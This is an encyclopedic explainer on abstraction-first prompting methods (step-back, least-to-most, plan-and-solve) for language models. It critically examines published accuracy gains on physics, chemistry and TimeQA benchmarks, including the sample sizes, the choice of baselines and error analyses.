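# Step-back and abstraction-first prompting of language models

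## What does it mean to have a model state principles before it answers?

Abstraction-first prompting is a family of techniques for getting better answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user words the prompt so that the model writes something general, such as a law of physics, a list of simpler subproblems, or a plan, before it answers the question. These techniques change the prompt without retraining the model.

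The three best-known methods are least-to-most, plan-and-solve and step-back prompting. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), a Google Research paper from May 2022, introduced a method in which a model breaks a hard problem into easier ones and solves those in order. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed a year later with a method that asks the model for a plan, using two sentences of instruction and no worked examples. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper from October 2023, introduced step-back prompting, in which a model first names the relevant concept or law. All three papers reported gains in accuracy, some of them large. It is harder to establish whether the general text the model wrote first produced those gains by guiding what came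 after it, partly because of how language models produce text.

### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything in front of it: the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of ways to choose the next token, sets out. For a three-token reply to a question q:

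p(w₁w₂w₃ | q) = p(w₁ | q) · p(w₂ | q, w₁) · p(w₃ | q, w₁, w₂)

Each token a model generates depends on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a stated principle can influence an answer only if it comes first.

The simplest way to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable one at every step. The same prompt then gives the same output each time, which suits experiments, and all three methods have some results obtained with greedy decoding or something close to it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that greedy decoding can discard a good sentence early because its first word is not the most likely one. The alternative is sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Repeated runs then differ, and a researcher can take a majority vote, choosing the most common final answer. A majority vote over sixteen samples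 is written maj@16.

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 58 text-based prompting techniques, defines a prompt as the input that guides a model's output. A few-shot prompt includes a few exemplars, which are worked examples of the task, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. In one exemplar from Zhou and colleagues, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the problem is to find how many they have together. The exemplar's answer first lists two smaller questions (how many does Anna have, and how many do they have together) and then works out 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12. For comparison, the researchers made another prompt by deleting the listed questions and keeping the arithmetic.

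A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Exemplars are one way to elicit it. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could elicit it without exemplars. On GSM8K, adding that sentence raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7%. Since a plain chain of thought already helps this much, it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

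GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects, including high-school physics and chemistry. MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems from the larger MATH collection.

### The intermediate text in a formula

Call the question q, the text that the model writes first z, and the answer a. The model produces z from q, then produces a from both. Adding up over every z that it might have written gives the chance of each answer:

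p(a | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) · p(a | q, z)

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu et al., 2022) was an early paper to write chain-of-thought prompting in this form, calling z the "thought". The sum is intractable because z ranges over all possible strings. The paper notes that researchers instead approximate it with a single z, or sample several and take the most common answer.

Suppose a model faced with a physics question writes down the right law in 90% of its attempts and something vague in the rest. It answers correctly 80% of the time after the right law and 30% of the time after the vague text, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A prompt that made it write the right law every time would raise accuracy only to 0.80. The remaining errors come from how the model uses the law, so more reliable recall would not fix them.

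Stating principles first adds an intermediate step between question and answer. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, say such a step is useful only if going straight from question to answer is harder than either of the two shorter steps. Some problems don't meet this condition, such as "Who was the president of the United States in 2000?", which offers no easier step to take first.

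The left-hand side of the formula is the chance of an answer when the model writes z before answering. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* that this differs from the chance that the same model gives the same answer with no intermediate text. A typical accuracy table compares these two quantities.

The question q also appears in the second factor, next to z, because of how people build the prompts. In the two-stage procedure of Kojima and colleagues, the second prompt combines the question, the reasoning and a request for the answer. The second prompt in step-back prompting repeats the problem beside the principles and tells the model to "solve the problem step by step by following the principles". In least-to-most prompting, the original problem returns as the last item on the list. The question is always in the prompt when the model answers,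 so the model may answer from the question alone.

In the formula, the stated principle has no effect on the answer if p(a | q, z) has the same value whatever z contains. The probabilities p(z | q) add up to 1, so the sum equals that value. Accuracy could still exceed that of a direct answer, because the longer prompt, or having any text before the answer, might help by itself. A higher score therefore does not show that the model used its principle, and a separate test is needed. *CALR* (2026) specifies such a test for reasoning carried in hidden vectors instead of words, which holds the question fixed, disables the intermediate step and checks whether the distribution of answers changes. Later experiments do something similar with written text.

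### The same gas question under five prompts

Zheng and colleagues use a multiple-choice question from MMLU about an ideal gas. The temperature doubles and the volume grows eightfold. What happens to the pressure? The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. With n unchanged, the new pressure is

nR(2T) / 8V = (2/8) · nRT/V = P/4

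so the pressure falls to a quarter of what it was.

When a prompt asks for the answer directly, the model writes no intermediate text z first. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi et al., 2024), a survey of prompting schemes, calls this input-output prompting. Asked a gas-law question this way, Google's PaLM-2L, the main model in the step-back experiments, chose the option in which the pressure falls by a factor of 16, a result of multiplying 2 by 8 instead of dividing. It then wrote PV = nRT correctly but repeated the wrong factor. The model had the law available but stated it too late to affect the choice, and its explanation followed the option it had already given.

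With a chain of thought, the model reasons about this gas before it answers. It might correctly reason that doubling the temperature doubles the pressure and multiplying the volume by eight divides it by eight, so the final pressure is two eighths, or a quarter, of the original. These steps rely on a general law but don't state it. Chains can also go wrong partway, as PaLM-2L's did in Zheng and colleagues' example.

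Step-back prompting splits the work into two calls to the model. In the first, the model gets a step-back question, which is a more general question derived from the original. For a problem about a gas, the step-back question was which physics principles lie behind it, and PaLM-2L replied with the ideal gas law and the meaning of each symbol. In the second call, with the original question and the law in the prompt, it replaced T by 2T and V by 8V, divided by 8V and chose the right option. This example is only an illustration, a single success picked by the method's inventors.

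A decomposition of the same problem, in the style of least-to-most prompting, could list two questions ahead of the original. How does the pressure change if the temperature doubles and the volume stays fixed? It becomes 2P. How does that pressure change if the volume then grows eightfold at constant temperature? It becomes 2P/8. The model answers the first, the software adds the answer to the next prompt, and so on until the original question comes up again with most of the work done. (The gas may in fact change in a different order. The final pressure depends only on the final temperature and volume.)

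A plan for the problem might be to list the quantities that change, find how they relate to the pressure, put in the new values, and compare the result with the old pressure. In plan-and-solve prompting, the model writes such a plan and carries it out in the same reply. It states the gas law only when it carries out the second step, so it could write the whole plan even if it had the law wrong.

### Abstraction, decomposition and plan

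All five prompts could lead to the same final answer, P/4, but the text before it is quite different for each prompt.

An abstraction covers many questions. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with Steve Jobs, for whom "which employer in 1990?" and "which employer in 2000?" both lead back to "what is his employment history?" Likewise, the gas law applies to a sealed tank on a fire or a balloon in a freezer as well as to the exam question. Decomposition, by contrast, splits one question into several narrower ones. For Jobs in 1990, the subquestions would be what he was doing that year, whether he had a job and, if so, who employed him.

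An abstraction omits the question's particulars, here the 2 and the 8, so no reader could recover the answer from PV = nRT alone. Step-back prompting therefore has to condition the answer on the question q as well as the principle, which leaves a chance that the model will bypass the principle. In a decomposition, the solved subproblems keep their numbers. Once the model has written 2P/8, it nearly has the answer, and the original question adds little.

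A plan puts actions in order. It may name a physical law but doesn't have to, since "find the relation between them" is a valid step. The border between planning and decomposition is blurry. Wang and colleagues describe their plan as a division of the task into smaller subtasks, and Schulhoff and colleagues group plan-and-solve with least-to-most under decomposition, but put step-back with the chain-of-thought techniques. A workable rule is that subproblems are questions with answers of their own, while the steps of a plan are things to do.

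In the strict philosophical sense, a first principle is a proposition that one cannot deduce from anything more basic. Zheng and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the ideal gas law and the Doppler effect. Physicists derive the ideal gas law from the motion of many small particles, and real gases depart from it. The Doppler effect follows from simpler facts about waves. The looser usage is tolerable if "first" means first relative to the question, so that a first principle is a general law from which the specific answer follows once the numbers are known. In that sense a stated law is a first principle, but a list of subproblems or a plan is not. Some abstractions don't qualify either. A person's employment history is broader than one job in one year, but it is a collection of facts rather than a principle.

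Even where the term "first principles" fits, it describes the law better than how the model arrives at it. People who recommend thinking from first principles usually mean breaking a problem down to basic truths and building back up from them. In step-back prompting, the model recalls a textbook formula from its training and applies it, much as a student does in an exam.

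## How does step-back prompting work on science questions, and what did it gain?

For science questions, Zheng and colleagues wrote one prompt template for each of the two calls in step-back prompting. In the first, they tell the model it is an expert in physics or chemistry and ask it to extract the concepts and principles involved in solving a problem. They follow this instruction with exemplars, each a question and its principles, and then the new question with the heading "Principles Involved:" for the model to complete. The step-back question is the same for every problem.

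The second prompt tells the model to follow those principles. It keeps the expert role and adds a worked answer to each exemplar. The templates have room for five exemplars, but the main experiments used one. The researchers did not use retrieval augmentation for the science questions, so every principle came from the model's training.

The question in the physics exemplar is how a net charge spreads over a spherical conductor. The principle is Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges. According to the worked answer, charges on the surface repel each other and so spread evenly, but a charged object nearby would disturb this pattern. The chosen option is therefore that all the charge is on the surface, in a pattern that depends on the surroundings.

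This exemplar correctly describes the force as inversely proportional to the square of the distance, but it gives the formula as F = k·q₁·q₂/r, without the square. Zheng and colleagues printed this error in both the October 2023 version and the March 2024 revision. It may be a typo that appears only in the paper. If the actual prompt had it too, the models were shown a wrong formula before every physics problem, and their accuracy still rose.

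The worked answer never uses the formula, which makes this less strange. Doubling the distance would halve the force under the printed formula and quarter it under the real law, but there are no numbers to put in. The answer also assumes, rather than derives, that the charge sits on the surface, a result that depends on the exponent being exactly two. The exemplar can therefore show a model how to lay out an answer without conveying much physics. The error does not settle whether a model used the principles it wrote for new problems, since those were different text. It could lead to a wrong answer on a test question about the force between two charges if the model copied the formula.

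In the chemistry exemplar, a chloride compound reacts with lead nitrate to form 0.0050 mol of solid, and the problem is to find the mass of chloride. The stated principles are short definitions of precipitation reactions, molar mass and the limiting reactant, which leave most of the work still to do. They don't include the most important fact, that each unit of lead chloride (PbCl₂) contains two chlorides. The worked answer gets this from the balanced equation and then computes 2 × 0.0050 mol × 35.45 g/mol ≈ 0.355 g.

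### Accuracy on physics and chemistry

Zheng and colleagues (ICLR 2024) tested step-back prompting on MMLU's high-school physics and chemistry questions, using PaLM-2L, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B. They compared it with asking the questions directly, adding "Let's think step by step", and putting "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" before them, a prompt other researchers had optimised for GSM8K. They also tried the direct and chain-of-thought prompts with one example. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

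| Prompt | PaLM-2L physics | PaLM-2L chemistry | GPT-4 physics | GPT-4 chemistry | Llama2-70B physics | Llama2-70B chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 66.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 |
| Direct, one exemplar | 64.0 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Chain of thought | 65.0 | 75.3 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Chain of thought, one exemplar | 61.5 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 59.6 | 68.1 |
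| Take a deep breath | 65.7 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 81.5 | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| Step-back | 73.2 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 64.8 | 66.7 |

Step-back prompting had the highest score in five of the six columns. The gains in the paper's abstract, 7 points in physics and 11 in chemistry, are for PaLM-2L compared with asking it the questions directly. The gains over the best of the other prompts were 6.8 and 5.2 points.

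The baseline matters even more for GPT-4. Step-back prompting raised its physics score by 15.1 points over direct questions, apparently the largest gain in the table, but "Let's think step by step" alone raised it by 13.5, so stating principles first added 1.6 points. In chemistry, the two prompts differed by 0.3 points, less than one question out of 203. Llama2-70B scored higher in chemistry with a one-exemplar chain of thought (68.1) than with step-back prompting (66.7).

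Answering directly, PaLM-2L made a mistake much like the one in its answer about the gas. The question described water flowing at 18 m/s through a pipe 2 cm across, which then widens to 3 cm. PaLM-2L first answered 12 m/s, then correctly explained that speed is inversely proportional to the square of the diameter. That rule gives 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s, while forgetting the square gives 12. Step-back prompting, which has the model write out the principles first, raised its physics score to 73.2. An ordinary chain of thought also has the model reason before answering, but it lowered the score slightly, to 65.0.

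The choice of exemplar could explain part of step-back prompting's lead in physics. The step-back prompts contained one exemplar, so the fairest comparison is with other one-exemplar prompts. In physics, however, those used a different problem, a calculation of the work needed to move a charge, and PaLM-2L did worse with it than with no exemplar. The comparison is cleaner in chemistry, where every prompt with an exemplar used the same chloride problem. There, PaLM-2L scored 81.8 with step-back prompting and 76.6 with a one-exemplar alternative.

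On GSM8K the advantage disappeared. PaLM-2L scored 75.8% when asked directly, 84.3% with step-back prompting, 84.4% with a zero-shot chain of thought and 84.5% with one ordinary exemplar. Zheng and colleagues also changed the method slightly, merging the principles and the solution into one exemplar in which each step has a label such as "Addition" or "Subtraction" followed by the calculation. Such a label is hardly a principle, since it only names the operation about to be performed. The result is therefore little evidence about the two-call procedure, though it suggests that such labels add nothing to a chain of thought.

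The researchers' explanation is that the principles in GSM8K are too simple to need recalling first. They also expect abstraction not to help when the answer is readily available, such as who was US president in 2000, or when the question already asks for the principle itself, such as the speed of light.

### What goes wrong after the right principle

One example pairing a question with its principles was enough to get PaLM-2L to state principles. When Zheng and colleagues added more pairs to the physics prompt, accuracy did not rise. They concluded that abstraction is an easy skill to demonstrate. A single example about charged spheres can't teach a model optics or mechanics, so presumably it shows what sort of text to write, and the physics is already in the model.

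The researchers then sorted the errors in every physics question that PaLM-2L still got wrong into five classes. In a principle error, the stated principles were wrong or incomplete. The other four classes are false facts, mathematical mistakes, losing track of the question, and faulty reasoning steps, all of which occur in the second call. These four made up more than 90% of the errors, and most of them were mistakes in reasoning or mathematics.

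PaLM-2L scored 73.2%, missing about 40 of the 151 questions. Most of these errors came from applying the principles. Faulty principles account for at most four, so recalling every principle correctly would have added less than 3 points.

One published example concerns an astronaut who weighs 800 N on Earth and lands on a planet with twice its mass and twice its radius. PaLM-2L recalled that the acceleration due to gravity is g = Gm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, m the planet's mass and r its radius. It put in the doubled values correctly:

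g = G(2m) / (2r)² = (2/4) · Gm/r²

This is half of Earth's gravity, so the astronaut weighs 400 N. PaLM-2L simplified the expression to Earth's value and answered 800 N, an error that a better statement of the principle would not have prevented.

In the example of a principle error, two spheres with charges of +5e and −6e touch briefly, where e is the elementary charge. PaLM-2L stated the conservation of charge and Coulomb's law, and accepted both +3e with −4e and +1.5e with −2.5e as possible outcomes because each pair adds up to −1e. It correctly applied the principles it had stated, but it had left out that charge comes only in whole multiples of e, which rules out the second pair.

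Some cases are harder to classify. In one, a student drops a 400 Hz alarm from a window and measures its frequency as it falls. PaLM-2L named the Doppler effect, then wrote that the alarm gets closer to the student, and so predicted a higher frequency. The researchers reasonably called this a factual error, because the alarm is moving away. But the stated principle described the Doppler effect only in general terms and left out which way the frequency changes when a source approaches or recedes. A stricter reader might count that as an incomplete principle too. The 90% figure depends on such judgements, which the researchers made about their own method.

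In two of the published failures, PaLM-2L did not follow the principles in its prompt. In one, about a tennis ball that falls 6 metres, the listed principles included v = u + at, which relates final speed v to initial speed u, acceleration a and time t. For a fall of about 1.1 seconds from rest, this gives roughly 11 m/s. PaLM-2L instead cited a principle of "Horizontal motion", which was not on the list, and divided distance by time to get 5.36 m/s, which is the average speed during the fall, not the final speed. The researchers classed this case as a reasoning error because of a separate mistake, in which PaLM-2L correctly attributed the discrepancy in the students' measurements to air resistance but then chose the option in which the ball changes shape.

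The other failure involves a helium balloon at different temperatures. The stated principles were the ideal gas law, the volume of a sphere, absolute temperature and absolute zero. The solution began with Charles's law and Gay-Lussac's law, which follow from the ideal gas law but were not on the list. The model worked out that the cube of the circumference is proportional to temperature, then chose the option describing a cubic relationship. The principle of absolute zero pointed to the correct option, a temperature at which the cube would reach zero. These cases show that a model can depart from its principles even when instructed to follow them, but not how often this happens, because the researchers picked them to illustrate types of error.

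### How far 151 questions can go

The standard error of a test score is the typical gap between the score on one set of questions and the score on an endless supply of similar questions. For a proportion p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n). PaLM-2L's step-back score in physics gives

√(0.732 × 0.268 / 151) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. The direct score has an error of 3.8 points. The gain of 6.8 points is less than twice either figure.

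Both prompts were tested on the same questions, so a better comparison uses only the questions where the outcome changed. Zheng and colleagues report that step-back prompting corrected 20.5% and introduced errors in 11.9%. Their wording doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, but they must be shares of all 151 questions, which means 31 wrong answers were corrected and 18 right answers became wrong. If they were instead shares of the answers that were wrong and right without step-back prompting, about 10 would have been corrected and 12 made wrong, and accuracy would have fallen rather than risen.

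The net gain on this count is 13 questions, or 8.6 points, somewhat more than the difference between the five-run averages. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 49 changed answers would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 18 would occur about 9% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about zero to 18 points. Step-back prompting probably did help PaLM-2L with physics, but the size of the gain is very uncertain from these data. The method also spoiled 18 answers that the model would otherwise have got right, about three for every five it repaired.

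The researchers give a standard deviation over the five runs with each score, and for most prompts it is 2 points or less. All five runs used the same 151 questions, so this spread does not show how much the scores would change with a different 151. It therefore does not reduce the uncertainty calculated above.

The variation between runs may not show much about the answers, which should hardly have changed under greedy decoding. The scoring was random, though, because PaLM-2L also judged whether each answer matched the key, and it sampled its verdicts. In four trials on 100 examples, it agreed with human ratings 97% to 99% of the time, so scoring alone could account for a point or two of variation. Averaging over a hundred runs would remove nearly all of that noise but would not reduce the 3.6 points of sampling error.

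The evidence is stronger in chemistry. PaLM-2L's gain of 10.9 points over direct questions is 22 questions out of 203, or about 2.6 standard errors even if one treats the two scores as independent. Its lead over a chain of thought with one exemplar is only 1.3 standard errors. GPT-4's advantage over a chain of thought is two or three questions in physics and less than one in chemistry, and Llama2-70B's deficit in chemistry is about three questions. These differences are too small to show which prompt is better. Of these tests, only GSM8K, with a standard error of about 1 point, is large enough to detect a modest advantage over a chain of thought, and step-back prompting had no advantage there.

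### Later tests by other groups

Most independent results come from papers that used step-back prompting as a baseline for a newer method, with different models and questions. These researchers had no reason to tune it carefully, since a weak baseline makes a new method look better. The original researchers had an incentive to make step-back prompting look good, so it is useful to have both sets of results.

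In *RAISE*, a paper on retrieving documents for scientific reasoning, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared step-back prompting with chain-of-thought prompting on several science tests. They used Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) for the graduate-level questions of GPQA and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B for the rest. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested step-back prompting with GPT-4o-mini on the hardest subset of GPQA, putting both stages in a single zero-shot prompt. The GPT-4o-mini results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the others are accuracies.

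| Test | Model | Chain of thought | Step-back | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.4 | 44.4 | Oh and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o-mini | 41.6 | 42.4 | Xiang and colleagues |
| SuperGPQA science, hard | Llama 3.1-8B | 4.5 | 5.0 | Oh and colleagues |
| SuperGPQA science, middle | Llama 3.1-8B | 15.1 | 15.1 | Oh and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro biology | Llama 3.1-8B | 51.9 | 56.5 | Oh and colleagues |
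| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Llama 3.1-8B | 25.4 | 22.7 | Oh and colleagues |
| MMLU college chemistry | Llama 3.1-8B | 49.5 | 43.0 | Oh and colleagues |

The differences on GPQA are tiny. The Mistral scores correspond to 88 and 84 correct answers out of 198. Chemistry gave PaLM-2L its largest gain, but here scores fell on both chemistry tests. Oh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the background knowledge for methods of this kind, and so produce unsupported intermediate steps that can make them do worse than reasoning directly. That explanation fits a procedure that relies on what the model already knows, but it doesn't explain why the same small model gained 4.6 points in biology. The college chemistry test also has only 100 questions, so the 6.5-point drop there is weak evidence by itself.

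Results on mathematics are also mixed. Xiang and colleagues found that step-back prompting scored 47.5% on difficult competition problems, compared with 44.5% for chain of thought. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*, tested both methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Step-back prompting did better on GSM8K, 92.5% to 90.7%, but worse on the algebra problems of AQUA-RAT, 81.1% to 84.3%, a difference of about eight questions.

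Zhao and colleagues also ran both prompts on BBH, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. Step-back prompting scored higher on 15 of them and averaged 77.3% against 75.2%. It scored lower on counting objects, multi-step arithmetic and tracking objects as they change places, which depend on carrying out each step correctly. Its largest gain, from 44.4% to 60.0%, was on sorting words into alphabetical order. That task requires recalling hardly any principles beyond the alphabet, so some of the prompt's benefit on other tasks may also come from something other than the principles, such as a more careful layout.

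*CogBench* (2024), a set of experiments borrowed from cognitive psychology, compared chain-of-thought and step-back prompting on five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, by adding a short instruction to the end of each question. On a task about updating probabilities, a chain of thought improved performance by 9.01% and step-back prompting by 3.10%. A two-stage choice task measured how far a model's choices reflect which first-stage options lead to which second-stage ones, rather than just repeating whatever was rewarded last. This measure rose by 64.59% with a chain of thought and by 118.59% with step-back prompting. Abstraction may help a model represent a problem's structure more than it helps with the calculation, which would fit the errors PaLM-2L made in physics. *CogBench* presents this as an initial observation, based on two measures and five models.

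*Towards Generalist Prompting for Large Language Models by Mental Models* (2024) also found that step-back prompting did well on science and engineering subjects, and attributed this to the abstractions being concepts from the subject.

Chain-of-thought prompting, the standard baseline, is less stable than these comparisons suggest. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested it across several models and benchmarks. With all models combined, the largest gain was 2.78 points on a set of numerical reasoning tasks, and this gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Most of the differences between step-back and chain-of-thought prompting in the later tests are about that size.

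A related experiment bears on whether principles help when people write them instead of the model. In *Mechanisms of Matter* (2025), a benchmark on making materials, researchers wrote guidance telling models to consider matters such as how a material's structure determines its properties. Compared with "let's think step by step", this guidance raised the accuracy of a small model, Marco-o1, by 4.2 points and shortened its output by a fifth. The method resembles step-back prompting with people writing the principles in the first call, but the guidance was the same for every question, so it cannot have named the particular law each one needed.

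*PhysicsMind* (2026) tested prompts built around physical principles on visual questions about mechanics, using GPT-4o and GPT-5. These prompts helped most when the answer took several steps of physical reasoning, such as predicting what happens to an object when someone pulls the paper from under it. For levers in balance, a direct prompt did almost as well. The choice of prompt also affected GPT-5 less than GPT-4o. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) found something similar for prompts that ask for reasoning or a plan. Those prompts gained about 4 to 5 points on models that did not already reason by themselves, with no measurable gain on models that did.

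## Why does asking a broader question help a model find facts?

Zheng and colleagues also used step-back prompting on questions about people, places and dates, where there is no law to recall. Each question gets its own step-back question, which software uses as a search query to fetch passages that might contain the answer (retrieval augmentation).

"Take a Step Back" uses as its main example the question "Estella Leopold went to which school between Aug 1954 and Nov 1954?" Leopold was a botanist, and few texts about her are likely to mention those months. The step-back question asks for her education history, which an ordinary biography would cover.

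The model writes the step-back question from an exemplar and an instruction to paraphrase the original into something more generic and easier to answer. The exemplars for questions like Leopold's drop the dates. For example, "Which position did Knox Cunningham hold from May 1955 to Apr 1956?" becomes a question about every position he held in his career. The software then searches twice, once with the original question and once with the step-back question, and puts the passages from both searches above the original question in a final prompt. The model is instructed there not to contradict the passages if they are relevant, and to ignore them if they aren't.

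The model must still reason over the dates. Instructor's *step back prompting*, a documentation page for a Python library, works through the Leopold example with a model that lists three degrees: a bachelor's from Wisconsin–Madison in 1948, a master's from Berkeley in 1950 and a doctorate from Yale in 1955. August to November 1954 falls between the last two, so she was presumably at Yale, working on the doctorate. The list gives the years of the degrees, not of enrolment, so this is an inference, though a safe one. PaLM-2L made a similar inference in one of the successes that Zheng and colleagues published. A passage dated Carmel Hanna's appointment as minister for employment and learning to 2001, and the model inferred that she still held the post in May 2002.

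The researchers hypothesize that facts about a high-level concept, such as an education history, are much more accessible than low-level details. This fits how other researchers built TimeQA, the dataset containing the Leopold question. According to *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025), they mined facts that change over time from the database Wikidata, matched them to Wikipedia pages, had crowdworkers check the dates, and generated questions from these facts. Each question therefore has a page with the relevant facts, but that page need not contain the interval in the question. A search that includes "Aug 1954" could just as easily return pages about other events from that month.

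### Where the 27 points came from

The table gives PaLM-2L's percentage accuracy on TimeQA and three other datasets, with GPT-4 in the last row for comparison. Zheng and colleagues did not run step-back prompting with GPT-4 on these datasets, so all the evidence here is about one model from 2023.

| Method | TimeQA | TimeQA easy | TimeQA hard | SituatedQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
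| Direct | 41.5 | 42.6 | 40.4 | 54.3 | 35.5 | 82.8 |
| Chain of thought | 40.8 | 41.8 | 39.8 | 56.4 | 38.7 | 83.6 |
| Chain of thought, one exemplar | 38.1 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 76.8 |
| Retrieval | 57.4 | 67.8 | 46.8 | 59.3 | 39.6 | 84.2 |
| "Step-Back" | 66.0 | 70.4 | 61.6 | 57.5 | 42.6 | 82.7 |
| Step-back with retrieval | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 42.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4, direct | 45.6 | 48.9 | 42.6 | 63.2 | 38.5 | 78.3 |

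The abstract of the step-back paper reports a gain of 27 points on TimeQA, from 41.5% for PaLM-2L answering from memory to 68.7% for step-back prompting with retrieval. Ordinary retrieval, with the original question as the only query, reached 57.4%. So 15.9 of the 27.2 points came from having passages to read, and the broader question added the other 11.3.

The 11.3-point gain on TimeQA is still the paper's best result for step-back prompting. TimeQA has 5,226 questions, so the gain is about 590 more correct answers, and the standard error of each score is under 0.7 points. The gain in physics was about ten more correct answers.

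The dataset has an easy half and a hard half. On the easy questions, ordinary retrieval added 25.2 points and the broader question added another 7.4. On the hard ones, ordinary retrieval added only 6.4 points and the broader question added another 15.5. This is what one would expect if the original questions in the hard half often make poor search queries.

The full method searches twice and ordinary retrieval searches once, so some of the 11.3 points may come from the extra passages rather than from the second query being broader. A fair control would run the second search with a reworded version of the original question, but the paper doesn't include one.

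The introduction also mentions improvements of "up to 36%" over chain-of-thought prompting and the "take a deep breath" prompt, without naming the benchmark. The only results that fit are from the easy half of TimeQA, where step-back prompting with retrieval scored 75.2% and chain-of-thought prompting with one exemplar scored 39.3%, a difference of 35.9 points. But only the step-back system had passages to read. Ordinary retrieval scored 67.8%, so it accounts for 28.5 of the 35.9 points. The chain-of-thought prompt was also a weak baseline, since PaLM-2L scored higher (42.6%) when asked directly. The natural comparison would have been chain-of-thought prompting with retrieved passages, but the results don't include it.

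### The row without retrieval

The row labelled "Step-Back", with no mention of retrieval, shows a score of 66.0% on TimeQA, only 2.7 points below the full method. PaLM-2L appears to have answered the step-back question from memory and then used its own answer. If so, recalling a person's whole career first raised accuracy by 24.5 points without any search and beat ordinary retrieval by 8.6 points, which would be strong evidence for abstraction.

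But the row could also mean that the model received passages for the step-back question only, and that the full method added the passages for the original question. The paper's description of the method supports this reading, because there the step-back question is used to retrieve the facts. The appendix also supports it, though not conclusively. Its only template for the final answer on TimeQA and SituatedQA has room for passages from both searches, and it has no template for answering a step-back question from memory. Several of the published successes refer to "the context", but nothing indicates which row they belong to. The row and its numbers are the same in the first version, from October 2023, and the revision of March 2024.

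It is therefore unclear whether the 66.0% result used retrieved passages, and citing it as a gain from abstraction alone would be a mistake. If it did use them, it would provide most of the missing control, because each method would have used one search. The broader query would then beat the original by 8.6 points on TimeQA but lose to it by 1.8 points on SituatedQA and 1.5 on StrategyQA.

### What still went wrong on TimeQA

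Zheng and colleagues sorted the full method's remaining errors into four classes and found that the step-back question rarely caused them. In 45% of the errors, the search failed to find the relevant information despite a good step-back question. In more than half, the passages were relevant but the model still reasoned to a wrong answer. These two classes don't overlap by definition, so bad step-back questions and mistakes by the scoring model together account for less than 5%.

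The full method got 31.3% of the questions wrong. Failed searches accounted for about 14 of those percentage points and faulty reasoning for about 16. Reasoning is the larger problem, as it was in physics, but on TimeQA a better search engine would help nearly as much as better reasoning.

The researchers also counted how often the broader question corrected an answer or made it wrong. Compared with ordinary retrieval, it fixed 21.6% and introduced errors in 6.3%. These figures don't match the 11.3-point gain in the accuracy table. They imply a gain of 15.3 points if they are shares of all questions, or 5.6 points if they are shares of the previously wrong and previously right answers, respectively. Perhaps the count covered only part of the data. On either reading, the broader question corrected at least 2.5 answers for each one it made wrong, a better ratio than the 31 to 18 in physics.

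### Three other datasets

The gains were smaller on SituatedQA, MuSiQue and StrategyQA. SituatedQA has questions whose answers depend on a date or place, such as when a Canadian team last won the Stanley Cup as of 2002. MuSiQue chains simple questions into harder ones. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require facts they don't mention, such as "Is shrimp scampi definitely free of plastic?" The step-back question for that example is what shrimp scampi contains.

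Adding the broader question to ordinary retrieval raised scores by 1.7 points on SituatedQA, 3.2 on MuSiQue and 2.2 on StrategyQA. Only the MuSiQue gain is more than twice its standard error, even before allowing for scores that varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. On StrategyQA, step-back prompting without retrieval scored about the same as asking directly (82.7% against 82.8%). The gain with retrieval, from 84.2% to 86.4%, amounts to only five of the dataset's 229 questions. On SituatedQA, GPT-4 did better from memory (63.2%) than PaLM-2L did with two searches (61.0%).

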